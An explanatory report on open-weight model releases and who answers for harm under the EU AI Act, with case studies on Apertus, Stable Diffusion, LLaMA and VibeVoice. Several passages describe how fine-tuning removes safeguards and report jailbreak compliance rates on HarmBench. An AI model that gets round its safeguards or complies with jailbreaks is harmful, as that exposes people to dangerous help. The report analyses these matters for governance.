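# Open-weight models released for research, and who answers when they cause harm

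## What a research release is, and what it means to answer for harm

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and change, whatever its licence. Companies, universities and public laboratories all publish such models. A research release is the publication of a model's weights as an output of research, usually alongside a paper, and the releaser is the person or body that first publishes them. Other people adapt some of these models, build products on them and use them in decisions about people who have never heard of the releaser. When one of those people is harmed, several parties might have to answer for it, and "answering" could mean several different things. The European Union's AI Act, its general law on artificial intelligence, lifts some duties from research and from open-source publication.

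### Weights, fine-tuning and safeguards

A language model predicts text, and what it can do depends mostly on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. During training, a computer repeatedly has the model predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a stretch of text, measures the error, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. The developers stop after trillions of tokens and save the weights in a file. Anyone with that file and a large enough computer can run the model.

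*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, treats the weights as the part that matters most for governance. A developer that releases the weights gives strangers everything they need to adapt the model, even if it keeps its data and code secret. The usual way to adapt a model is fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples, such as clinical notes or legal translations.

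Safeguards are training, filters or other measures meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. Developers create many of them by training the model to refuse certain requests. Those refusals are stored as numbers in the model's file, like everything else it learns, so further training can undo them. Özcan and colleagues report that well-meaning users sometimes weaken safeguards by accident while fine-tuning a model for something harmless, and that standard tests often miss the change. A person running the weights at home can also leave off any filter that sits outside the model.

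### Apertus

Apertus is a useful example of a research release because its makers documented almost everything about it. Two Swiss federal universities, EPFL in Lausanne and ETH Zurich, published it in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). EPFL's release announcement, *Apertus*, describes a largely public effort that used more than 10 million hours of processor time on the centre's supercomputer and money from the board that oversees the federal universities. Partners also contributed, chiefly the telecommunications company Swisscom.

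The model comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters. *Apertus*, the technical report by Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), describes training both on about 15 trillion tokens of text. Each size has a basic version and an "Instruct" version, which is further trained to follow instructions. The licence is Apache 2.0 (CSCS, 2026), which allows commercial use. The makers also published their training code, intermediate versions of the model and the scripts that prepare the data. Developers of open-weight models tend to keep these back, so Apertus is more open than most.

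Regulators sort models partly by the amount of computation that went into training, counted in floating-point operations (single additions or multiplications, abbreviated FLOP). A common rule of thumb gives the figure:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

For every token, each parameter takes part in roughly two operations when the model makes its prediction and four more when the training program works out the correction. For the larger Apertus model that comes to

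6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 operations.

Hernández-Cano and colleagues counted the operations component by component and got 6.74 × 10^24. This is about 7% more than the rule gives, mostly because the rule leaves out the comparisons between tokens in a passage. For the smaller model, the rule gives 7.2 × 10^23.

These figures bear on whether Apertus is a general-purpose AI model, the AI Act's term for a model that can do a wide range of distinct tasks and be built into many systems. Under the indicative test in the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), as the Commission explains it in a set of questions and answers, a model normally counts if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Training the larger Apertus model took about 63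 times that many operations, and training the smaller one took about 7 times as many.

The threshold is low by current standards. A model with one billion parameters would reach it after some 17 trillion tokens of training, and the Commission had models of about that size in mind. An earlier draft set it lower, at 10^22, according to Freshfields, a law firm. Computation isn't the only test, though. A model that only transcribes speech may fall outside the category however much computation its training took, and a versatile model below the threshold may fall inside. Apertus translates, answers questions and holds conversations, so it is unlikely to be excluded for being too narrow. Its training computation is below 10^25, the point at which the Act presumes systemic risk.

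### What the releaser gives up

Swisscom's business customers can use Apertus through Swisscom's platform, and people elsewhere can use it through a service called the Public AI Inference Utility. Either way, every request passes through the operator's computers, so the operator can keep logs, screen requests, close an account, install a corrected version overnight or shut the service down. Most closed models, such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude, are available only through services like these.

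The other way is to download the weights from Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. The copy then runs on the downloader's machine, where the makers can't see what happens, so they know about its use mostly from what people choose to mention. Swissinfo's *has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*, a review published one year after the launch, reports that Apertus had passed four million downloads by September 2026. Its community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, was aware of at least 70 outside deployments and a little over a hundred derivative versions. Downloads are a poor measure of real use, so the gap doesn't imply millions of hidden deployments.

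Developers can neither patch nor recall the copies of a model that others have downloaded. The Swiss team released Apertus 1.5 in July 2026, with better reasoning and the ability to understand images, but the new version did not change the old copies. The organisers of Hack Apertus, a series of programming events that began in October 2026, offer participants both the 2025 model and the new one. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues for publishing more American open models but grants that a downloaded model has no "kill switch".

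Releasers keep some control at the point of download. Anyone who wants the Apertus 1.5 weights has to log in to Hugging Face and accept conditions, which gives the releaser a list of first recipients. But the Apache licence lets those recipients pass copies on. Licences that forbid particular uses are also hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used in Chinese military work despite an explicit ban.

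Because anyone can train the safeguards away, Hernández-Cano and colleagues, who built Apertus, focused on the data, filtering out personal information and toxic text before training. They left it to whoever builds a product to add resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse. This choice shows in their results on HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests. The larger Instruct model complied with 10.3% of plain requests and 36.2% of requests that used jailbreaks written by people. Qwen2.5-72B, an open-weight model of similar size from the Chinese company Alibaba, complied with 13.1% and 10.1% respectively.

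The team's reasoning seems right for a determined attacker, who could remove better refusals by fine-tuning the model. It is less convincing for an ordinary firm that downloads the Instruct model and offers it to customers without adding anything. The team did warn such firms in a safety advisory to deploy Apertus only after extensive adaptation to the intended use and further testing. The team thereby left that work to the firms, but whether it also transferred responsibility to them depends on the applicable law.

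How much damage an open model could do depends partly on how capable it is. As of December 2026, the strongest open-weight models are Chinese and some months behind the best closed ones. In September, Hedlin listed GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8 among the most capable. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months on its index of general capability. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK's AI Security Institute measured a lag of four to seven months in cyberattack skills, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The gap also varies with the test. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose contents developers cannot see. Apertus does not compete with the strongest models. An engineer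 at Artificialy, a Swiss company that works with it, told Swissinfo that the first version was about two years behind the best American models when it came out. The harms it causes are therefore likely to be mostly ordinary ones, such as a mistranslated document or a wrong answer about a medicine.

### The chain of actors

Several parties usually stand between the published file and the person who gets hurt. Apertus has been in use long enough for the table to name real parties in most of these roles. The names come from Swissinfo and EPFL's July 2026 announcement, *Apertus 1.5*. The injured person in the last row is hypothetical.

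| Actor | What they do | Example | What they can still control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Releaser | First publishes the weights | EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS | Training data, testing, documentation, the decision to publish |
| Host | Runs the download site | Hugging Face | Access to its own copy |
| Downstream modifier | Changes the published model | AI Singapore, which adapted it to Southeast Asian languages | Its own training examples and tests |
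| Builder of a product | Puts the model into a tool for others | Artificialy | Filters, instructions, the documents the tool can search |
| Deployer | Uses the tool in its own professional activity | The canton of Ticino, for translating administrative documents | Which tasks to hand over, and who checks the results |
| User | Operates the tool | An official in the canton's migration office | Whether to rely on a given answer |
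| Injured person | Suffers the harm | Someone whose residence papers come out wrong | Usually nothing |

One organisation can have several of these roles. EPFL is a releaser, and it is also a modifier because its researchers used Apertus as one of the bases for MeditronFO, a framework for building medical models. Bajour, a news outlet in Basel, is both a builder and a deployer because it developed its own Apertus tool for searching parliamentary transcripts and uses it in its newsroom.

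The labels that organisations choose for themselves do not indicate their legal position. Public AI calls itself the "official international deployer" of Apertus in *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). Under the AI Act, a deployer uses a system in its own work, whereas a service that offers a chatbot to the public looks more like the builder of a product. The Act's term "provider" covers whoever develops a model or system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under their own name. Placing it on the market means first supplying it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, paid or free. The organisation that releases a model can be the model's provider, while the one that builds a system containing it is the provider of that system.

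Finding where something went wrong can be hard even when everybody cooperates. Liip, a digital agency in Zurich, tested Apertus in a tool that answers residents' questions about the city, and the tool got Zurich's population wrong. Swissinfo reports that the model was only partly to blame, because the search software around it had failed to pick out the most recent source.

### Four ways of answering for harm

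People often take answering for harm to mean regulation, in which a public authority checks whether a provider has done what the law requires. The authority can act before anyone is hurt. Under the AI Act, providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, give information to those who build on their model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. These duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, a month before Apertus came out. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce them with fines, which do not go to victims.

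In a case for civil damages, the injured person brings the claim and generally has to show a loss and connect it to something the defendant did or supplied. A provider can lose such a case even if its paperwork is in order, and can win despite having broken several rules if the breaches had nothing to do with the injury.

The state brings criminal cases and usually has to prove intent or serious carelessness. The most obvious defendant is a user who sets out to commit fraud with a model. A university that published the weights years earlier would be criminally liable only in unusual circumstances, though a releaser who knew of a specific criminal plan and helped it along would be easier to prosecute.

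Colleagues, funders and ethics boards can hold researchers professionally and morally responsible for a release that broke no law, and researchers can hold themselves responsible. Hernández-Cano and colleagues took on some of this responsibility before publishing the Apertus models. They tested the models by hand for dangerous uses, including help with weapons and medical disinformation, and judged that nothing they found justified a delay. They wrote this judgement down, which gives outsiders something definite to dispute. They also opened a public page where anyone can report bad outputs.

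A hypothetical case shows how separate these are. A university in the EU publishes a model of about Apertus's size under a free licence and meets the conditions of the AI Act's open-source exemption, so it does not have to keep technical documentation for the authorities or write any for developers who build products with the model. A small company uses the model in an app for patients, the app gives a wrong dose, and a patient is hospitalised. The Commission cannot fine the university for the missing documentation, but it could fine it for having no copyright policy or no summary of the training data, because the exemption does not cover those duties.

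The patient's claim for damages is a separate matter. The European Commission states that its guidelines "apply solely to the AI Act and not to other Union laws", and civil liability law has its own rules and conditions for free software. A prosecutor would want to know who understood the danger and went ahead anyway. The university's ethics board might ask why nobody tested the model on medical questions before release. The university may have a good answer in each case, but it would need a different argument each time, and its exemption from the documentation duty would not be enough for any of them.

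## How two research models came into wide use: Stable Diffusion and LLaMA

In the hypothetical dosing case, it is at least clear who published the model. The companies behind Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in 2022, disputed who had the right to publish one version of it, and people later used the model to make sexual images of children. No one disputed that Meta released LLaMA, a 2023 language model, but Meta intended it only for approved researchers and lost control of it within about a week.

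### Who made Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion uses a method from *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2022). Four of the paper's five authors were at LMU Munich and Heidelberg University, and the fifth, Patrick Esser, was at Runway, a New York company. They trained a model to remove random noise from pictures. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise, and the model removes it step by step, guided by a written description. The model works on a compressed version of the picture, which takes far less computation than handling every pixel.

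Stability AI, a London start-up, supplied the computers to train Stable Diffusion. According to its *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement*, Esser and Robin Rombach of LMU led the work, and the model was trained for about a month on a cluster of 4,000 processors. The training images came mainly from a subset of LAION-5B, an index of some 5.8 billion links to captioned images on the web. LAION, a nonprofit that makes research datasets, had compiled the index from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

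Stability AI offered Stable Diffusion to about 1,000 researchers on 10 August 2022 and to everyone on 22 August, according to the news site ActuIA. It needed less than 10 gigabytes of graphics memory, so a good home computer could run it.

Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* describes two protections. The first was a licence that permitted commercial use but restricted what people could do with the model. It made ethical and legal use "your responsibility" and required anyone who passed the model on to include the licence. The second was a classifier that checked finished pictures and removed unwanted ones. It was a separate program that home users could switch off, and Stability wrote that its settings could be "readily adjusted".

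### The quarrel over version 1.5

Later in 2022, Runway published version 1.5 of Stable Diffusion on Hugging Face. Stability asked the site to take it down, calling the release a leak of intellectual property. In a thread titled *Legal issue(s)*, a Hugging Face employee, julien-c, flagged the dispute and invited both companies to explain themselves publicly. Runway's chief executive replied that there had been no breach, named Esser and Rombach as the developers, and thanked Stability for its "compute donation". Stability then withdrew the request.

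Some users in the thread argued that nobody could have stolen the model, because the licence on earlier versions was irrevocable and covered anything built from them. This probably overstates what the licence covered, because permission to build on a published model and share the result doesn't oblige a developer to publish every new version it trains.

About a year later, after the model had become notorious, Stability told the Associated Press that it had not released version 1.5. This is consistent with its earlier complaint, since one company can own a model that another publishes. But Stability was now distancing itself from a model it had claimed when people were eager to have it, at a time when they wanted someone to answer for it.

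### What people did with the model

IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), an opinion article by AI safety specialists, collects much of the evidence of harm. Researchers at Stanford and the child-safety nonprofit Thorn reported in June 2023 that offenders were fine-tuning open image models on real abuse pictures to produce new images of specific victims. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity, studied more than 11,000 AI-generated images posted on one dark-web forum in a month and classed nearly 3,000 as criminal. Graphika, an analytics firm, found dozens of "undressing" services that turn ordinary photographs of adults and children into fake nudes. Offenders have used such images for extortion.

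These harms are well documented, but Stable Diffusion's share of them is less certain. The forum count covers images from any generator, and IEEE Spectrum says only that the undressing services are "likely" to include some based on Stable Diffusion. The most direct evidence is from the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied online abuse, which called version 1.5 "the most popular model for generating explicit imagery", as O'Brien and Hadero (2023) reported in *Study shows AI image-generators are being trained on explicit photos of children*. A precise figure may never exist, because there are no logs from home users.

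### Abuse images in the training data

Thiel examined LAION-5B for the Observatory in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (December 2023). He compared its entries with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, so he could find matches without looking at the pictures. He then used classifiers and searches for similar images to find candidates that were not on any list, and outside organisations checked them. He found more than 3,200 suspected abuse images.

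Each organization in the supply chain defended its conduct. LAION (2023) said that its dataset contained only links, that it had filtered them before publication, and that it was taking the dataset down as a precaution. Common Crawl's director told O'Brien and Hadero that it was "incumbent on" LAION to filter what it took. Stability said it hosted only filtered versions of the model. But 404 Media found that LAION's leaders had discussed the danger in public chats as early as 2021. Their lead engineer wrote there that they had tried to remove such links but that there was "no guarantee all of them are out".

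Google had shown that a developer could act on such a danger in time. In 2022, it decided not to release its Imagen generator to the public after an audit found pornography and racist slurs in a LAION dataset that was part of the training data.

LAION spent eight months repairing the dataset to produce a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B. It matched the dataset against some 16 million fingerprints from child-protection organisations and removed 2,236 links (LAION, 2024). It calls this figure an upper bound and thinks many of the links were already dead. The bound covers only images that those organisations knew about, because fingerprint matching can't find uncatalogued ones. LAION seems to have allowed for this, since it also removed about 65 million entries that contained suspicious words and that a classifier had scored as very likely unsafe. People who want the new version must state their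 affiliation and agree to conditions.

LAION accepted more responsibility than any other party. It took "full accountability for the accuracy of our publications", though it complained that it had first heard of Thiel's findings from a Bloomberg journalist, one day before publication. It defended open datasets by arguing that outsiders can inspect them, as Thiel had done and could not have done with a company's secret data. But Thiel told O'Brien and Hadero that a dataset scraped from the whole internet "should have been confined to a research operation, if anything". Thiel's inspection did find the problem, but only after developers had trained widely used models on the data. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* adds that open datasets are hard to clean or withdraw when no central body hosts them.

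A cleaner dataset might not have prevented the harm by itself. Before Thiel's study, specialists believed that image models produced abuse imagery by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and from ordinary photographs of children. The Stanford group thought the abuse images in the training data probably made the problem worse, but finding them there doesn't show how much effect they had. Offenders could also fine-tune a model on their own examples.

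### Taking the model down

Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its original page at the end of August 2024, days after David Evan Harris, a researcher at Berkeley, had asked the company why it was still there. People had downloaded the model more than 6 million times in the preceding month, according to a count cited by IEEE Spectrum. Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. The timing makes that explanation doubtful, but Runway never conceded that abuse was the reason.

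Civitai, a site where people share image models, kept its copy. It told IEEE Spectrum that it did not know what data the model was trained on and would remove it only on evidence of misuse. A volunteer group had put up another copy on Hugging Face itself by early September 2024, and in November 2025 the site listed it with 2.36 million downloads. Lloyd Richardson of the Canadian Centre for Child Protection had foreseen this. In 2023 he told O'Brien and Hadero, "We can't take that back," since the model was already on so many people's machines.

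Neither O'Brien and Hadero's article nor IEEE Spectrum's mentions the university group, whose researcher had jointly led the project. Reporters and campaigners put their questions to the companies and LAION instead.

| Party | When it could have acted | Who asked it to answer | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION | Before publishing the dataset, by checking links against lists of known abuse images | Thiel and reporters | It withdrew the dataset and reissued a cleaned one |
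| LMU Munich group | Before the August 2022 release | Nobody in the two articles | The articles report nothing |
| Stability AI | When it trained the model on LAION's data, and again before the August release | Reporters and IEEE Spectrum | It denied releasing version 1.5 and filtered the data for later versions |
| Runway | Before publishing version 1.5 | Harris and IEEE Spectrum | It removed its own copy after almost two years |
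| Hugging Face and Civitai | At any time while they offered downloads | Thiel and IEEE Spectrum | Copies stayed available on both sites after Runway's removal |
| Operators of sites for making fake nudes | Before offering the service | San Francisco's city attorney | A lawsuit to shut down a group of such sites |

### LLaMA leaves the research community

Meta's *Introducing LLaMA*, published on 24 February 2023, offered a family of language models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. The licence allowed only noncommercial research use. Academics, public bodies, civil-society groups and industrial laboratories could apply for access, and Meta decided case by case to "prevent misuse". Successful applicants received the models' weights.

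About a week later, someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The files spread by torrent, which lets downloaders pass pieces of a file to one another, so there was no central copy to delete. CyberScoop reported that someone proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's code page. Meta did not deny the leak, and in a statement quoted in Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, it acknowledged that "some have tried to circumvent the approval process" and defended its release strategy. It began sending takedown requests, and at least one copy on the code-hosting site GitHub went offline.

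### Alpaca

Seventeen days after Meta announced LLaMA, *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, 2023) showed how cheaply others could build on it. The Stanford team started with 175 instructions and answers written by people, and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 generate 52,000 more in the same style for less than $500. They then fine-tuned the smallest LLaMA model on these examples, which took three hours on eight processors and cost less than $100. The five student authors compared the result with OpenAI's model without knowing which model had produced each answer. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. This was a small test by the model's own makers, but it suggested that a downstream modifier could turn LLaMA into a capable assistant for a few hundred dollars.

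The team restricted Alpaca to academic use because of LLaMA's licence and OpenAI's terms, and because it had "not designed adequate safety measures". It nevertheless published the recipe, the training examples and the code, and asked Meta for guidance on releasing the weights. It justified this partly by marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. The team argued that with such a simple recipe in public, the data, code and weights would add little danger. That is a reasonable argument for releasing those three, but the recipe was public only because the team had chosen to publish it. The team based that choice on a broader judgement that the benefits to research outweighed the help to bad actors.

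A public demo of Alpaca was online for less than a week, according to The Stanford Daily, but the code remained available. Taori and colleagues said they closed the demo because of hosting costs and the "inadequacies of our content filters."

### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leading Democrat and Republican on a Senate subcommittee on technology, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. In their letter, published by the US Senate (2023), they held Meta responsible for the leak because, given how weak the protections were, it "should have known that LLaMA would be broadly disseminated". They asked how Meta had vetted applicants and assessed the risk of a leak, and whether it had considered letting researchers use the model on Meta's own servers.

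The senators could cite little actual misuse. They named people who used LLaMA to automate conversations on the dating app Tinder, and the false and troubling answers that Alpaca gave. They also reported that LLaMA would write a message from a supposed son in trouble asking for money, while ChatGPT refused. This showed only that a fraudster could use the model. For spam and cybercrime, they wrote that misuse was "easy to imagine".

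Their strongest example of harm from an open model was the fake pornography people had made with Stable Diffusion. But they misreported a statistic about it, writing that 96% of such fakes feature women. The article they cite is about deepfake videos in general, and its headline gives 96% as the share that are pornographic.

Fraudulent text is hard to trace to a model, so the small number of known cases after three months doesn't show that LLaMA was harmless. But because there were so few, the senators were asking Meta to answer mainly for a risk it had created, while the questions to Runway and Stability were about injuries to real people.

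| Party | When it could have acted | Who asked it to answer | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Before release, by keeping the weights on its own servers or training the model to refuse | Two US senators | It sent takedown requests and later released a successor openly |
| Whoever leaked the files | Before sharing them | Nobody by name in Vice's article or the senators' letter | Neither reports a penalty |
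| Sites with copies | Once they learned of the leak | Meta | At least one copy went offline |
| The Alpaca team | Before publishing its recipe and demonstration | The senators criticised Alpaca but put their questions to Meta | The team closed the demonstration and left the code up |

### Meta's later releases

VentureBeat reported that Zuckerberg declined to comment on the letter but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to an "open science-based approach". Critics of the senators called the letter a threat to open-source AI. Six weeks after the letter, Meta (2023) released Llama 2, free for research and commercial use, so the leak does not seem to have led the company to tighten access.

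Meta later turned towards closed models, then partly reversed course in October 2026 by releasing the weights of Muse Spark Open. *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions* (Chen, 2026) describes a model with 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. Meta said it had given the model extra safety training and that the model met the thresholds of the company's internal risk framework. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) notes that Meta kept its more advanced model, Muse Wonder, proprietary. Meta now tests the model and lets anyone download it, whereas in 2023 it screened the people who wanted the weights.

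### VibeVoice, a case from 2025

Microsoft had a similar experience with a speech generator that could produce up to 90 minutes of conversation between four voices. Microsoft's *VibeVoice* (2025) records that the company released the model as a research project on 25 August 2025. Eleven days later, Microsoft removed the code because it had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent". It did not describe those uses or say whether they had harmed anyone.

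Microsoft reacted far faster than Runway and changed its next release. When it published a smaller speech model that December, it supplied the voices in a prepared format to reduce the risk of deepfakes, and users who wanted a custom voice had to contact the team, according to a copy of the project page (Microsoft, 2025). But the first model remained available. Microsoft's page still links to the weights of a version with 1.5 billion parameters, and in August 2026 anyone could download a larger version from the Hugging Face page *VibeVoice-7B-hf (Transformers-compatible version)*.

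## Deciding whether publication ends the research exemption

Microsoft described VibeVoice as a research project, and Meta licensed the first LLaMA for research only. Under the AI Act, such labels would not determine the releaser's obligations. The research exemption is a group of provisions excluding models and systems that are made solely for science or are still in development before marketing. A model that stays in the laboratory usually falls under at least one of these provisions, but publishing its weights can end that protection. Whether it does is fairly predictable for a company, but for a university it depends largely on whether giving a model away counts as a "commercial activity", and there is no case law on that yet.

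### Purpose and timing

Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models from the Act if their makers developed them and put them into service for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". Research must be the only purpose at both stages. A hospital team that trains a model to study how tumours grow, and runs it only for that study, qualifies. If the hospital also starts using the model to plan treatments, the team can no longer claim a sole purpose.

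Article 3(11) separately defines "putting into service" as supplying a system for first use directly to a deployer, or for one's own use in the EU, for its intended purpose. Wernick and Meding (2026), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, conclude that Article 2(6) covers in-house research and giving a system directly to a research partner, but not publishing it.

The Act does not define scientific research. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a legal analysis by an AI safety organisation, borrows a meaning from the EU's chemicals regulation, where the term means laboratory-scale work under controlled conditions that is not aimed at developing a product. Its examples include models built to study the inner workings of neural networks and a simulation of how a fruit fly walks and flies. It adds that the Commission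 might also accept science on the scale of CERN's particle collider. Scale seems a poor guide for AI, because training Apertus took millions of processor hours while a start-up can fine-tune a commercial product in an afternoon.

Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development only before a system or model is placed on the market or put into service, so a company can rely on it while building something it intends to sell. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions. It works more like a postponement than an exemption, because under Recital 25 (reproduced in the AI Act Explorer) a system must still comply once it reaches the market "as a result of such research and development activity".

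Article 3(63), which defines general-purpose AI models, contains a further exemption. It excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they are placed on the market, so until then even a very capable language model is not legally a general-purpose AI model. Wernick and Meding suspect that this is the only binding exemption for such models, because Articles 2(6) and 2(8) mention "AI models" but not general-purpose ones. That reading is doubtful, since Article 3(63) itself defines a general-purpose AI model as a kind of AI model. But the disagreement matters little for a release, because Articles 2(8) and 3(63) both stop applying once a model is placed on the market, and Article 2(6) probably doesn't cover publication.

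| Provision | What it leaves out | Where it stops | Binding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 2(6) | Systems and models made and put into service solely for science | At any other purpose and, on Wernick and Meding's reading, at publication | Yes |
| Article 2(8) | Research, testing and development | At the market, at putting into service, or at real-world testing | Yes |
| Article 3(63) | General-purpose models still in research, development or prototyping | At the market | Yes |
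| Recital 25 | The same work as Articles 2(6) and 2(8), with reasons | At the same points | No |
| Recital 97 | Models used solely for research, development and prototyping | At the market | No |
| Recital 109 | People who develop or use general-purpose models for scientific research | It gives no stopping point | No |

Recitals are the numbered explanations printed before the articles. Courts use them to interpret unclear articles, but a recital cannot cancel a duty in an article. This is a problem for universities, because recital 109 is the text most favorable to them. It refers to a person's purpose in developing the model and does not mention the market. A scientist who relied on it alone would probably lose, because the articles contain no matching exemption. It could still help persuade a court to read "commercial activity" narrowly.

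### Why an upload can count as marketing

A releaser places a model on the market when they first supply it in the EU in the course of a commercial activity. Under Article 3(10), the supply need not be paid for, so a free download can count.

The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models list a first upload to a public repository as an example of placing a model on the market. They treat the developer, not the site that hosts the files, as the provider. When EPFL and its partners put Apertus on Hugging Face, the provider's duties would therefore fall on them. The guidelines do not bind courts, but the Commission enforces the rules on general-purpose models, so a releaser would be unwise to ignore the guidelines. The upload example shows that uploading a model can place it on the market, but not that everyone who uploads a model is acting commercially.

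A university cannot use its public status as a defence, because Article 3(3) includes public authorities and "other" bodies among possible providers. A Swiss or American provider cannot rely on its location either, because the Act also applies to providers outside the EU if they place a model on the EU market.

A releaser's duties after publication depend on the type of model. Releasing a general-purpose model brings the duties that the Act sets for such models. Releasing a narrow model, such as one that only sorts X-rays, brings few or none, because the Act's heaviest rules for narrow AI apply to systems, and weights alone are not a system. They become one when someone adds further components, such as a user interface. Wernick and Meding warn that a demonstration on a website can be enough. They suggest that scientists with a model for a high-risk use publish only the weights, though they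 admit that the line between model and system is uncertain.

The rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but those for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and exam scoring, do not apply until 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026. Researchers working on high-risk systems therefore have about a year before the question becomes pressing.

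People who release image generators have less time. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has prohibited supplying a system that foreseeably produces child abuse images, or realistic intimate pictures of identifiable people without their consent, unless it has reasonable safeguards against this. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added this ban to the Act. The Omnibus mentions open-source releases when it explains which corrective measures are reasonable, so its drafters expected the ban to cover some of them. Wernick and Meding think the research exemption in Article 2(6) leaves "very narrow leeway" for work on prohibited systems, even inside a laboratory.

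### How ordinary publication can void the exemption

Wernick and Meding, who work on AI and law at the University of Tübingen, address their paper to machine-learning researchers. NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, encourages researchers to publish code and models with their papers so that others can check and extend the work. They argue that publishing a model goes beyond putting it into service, so Article 2(6) no longer protects it. If publishing also places the model on the market, the protection of Articles 2(8) and 3(63) ends at the same time. A scientist with no product or customers may then have duties that legislators designed for manufacturers, without a manufacturer's budget or lawyers.

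A company team may intend to comply with the Act when it launches a product, but publishing an early version with a paper could bring the whole project within its scope years sooner than planned.

Wernick and Meding are mostly careful to say that publication "may" void the exemptions, but their conclusion states that conference participants "are required to publish" their models, which doesn't match the encouragement described earlier. They also quote the Oxford dictionary, which defines research as systematic investigation, and suggest that uploading files might not be part of it. This argument is weak, since many scientists would reply that a result nobody can check is hardly research. The definition matters little anyway, because the Article 2(8) exemption ends once a model is placed on the market, whether or not the upload was itself research.

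It is hard to estimate how often this will matter. Wernick and Meding put the chance that the Act influences research above 50%. They reason mainly by analogy with the EU's data protection law, which caused trouble for cancer research and data science some time after it took effect. But they concede that research organisations are an "unlikely enforcement priority". A more likely harm than enforcement is that university lawyers will advise against publishing models that the Act would have allowed.

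### The case for leaving university releases alone

Freedom of science is a right under Article 13 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and recital 25 says the Act should respect it. One argument based on this right is that the Act does not apply to academic publication, because it does not mention it. Wernick and Meding answer that the Act protects scientific freedom through specific exemptions, and that these do not cover publishing. That is a fair answer to a claim of general immunity for scientists, but it is less convincing as an account of how courts would reason, because the Charter ranks above the Act and judges have to read unclear words in the Act consistently with it. The argument from the Charter is stronger against heavier duties. Having to run a risk-management system for the whole life of a published prototype could stop a small group from publishing at all, whereas having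 to summarise the training data would not.

A more promising argument is that universities do not supply models in the course of a commercial activity. Wernick and Meding take the usual meaning of that phrase from the Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on EU product rules, which defines it as supplying goods in a business-related context. Authorities judge this case by case, considering the goods, how regularly they are supplied, and the supplier's identity and intentions. A nonprofit can engage in commercial activity, but occasional supplies by charities or hobbyists do not count.

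Wernick and Meding want "commercial" to have a broader meaning in the AI Act, one that includes professional activity in general. They point out that the Act protects fundamental rights as well as safety, that public bodies can be providers, and that many high-risk uses are in public administration. If "commercial" excluded public bodies, they argue, the Act would lose its purpose. They also note that the Act exempts deployers' personal, non-professional use but has no such exemption for providers.

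These points are weaker than they look. The definition of "putting into service" does not mention commercial activity, so it covers an authority that builds a high-risk system for its own use, however narrowly a court reads "commercial". Legislators may have seen no need to exempt hobbyists as providers because the words "commercial activity" already did so. The broad reading also makes the word "commercial" almost redundant.

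A general-purpose model comes under the Act only when it is placed on the market, so on the narrow reading a public institute could publish a very capable model with no duties as its provider. The wider reading's one advantage is that it avoids this result, which a court might well hesitate to accept. Even so, the narrow reading seems better for a university that publishes a model once, with a paper and without a business partner. It becomes harder to defend when the university issues regular new versions, promotes the model to firms or develops it with a company that sells access.

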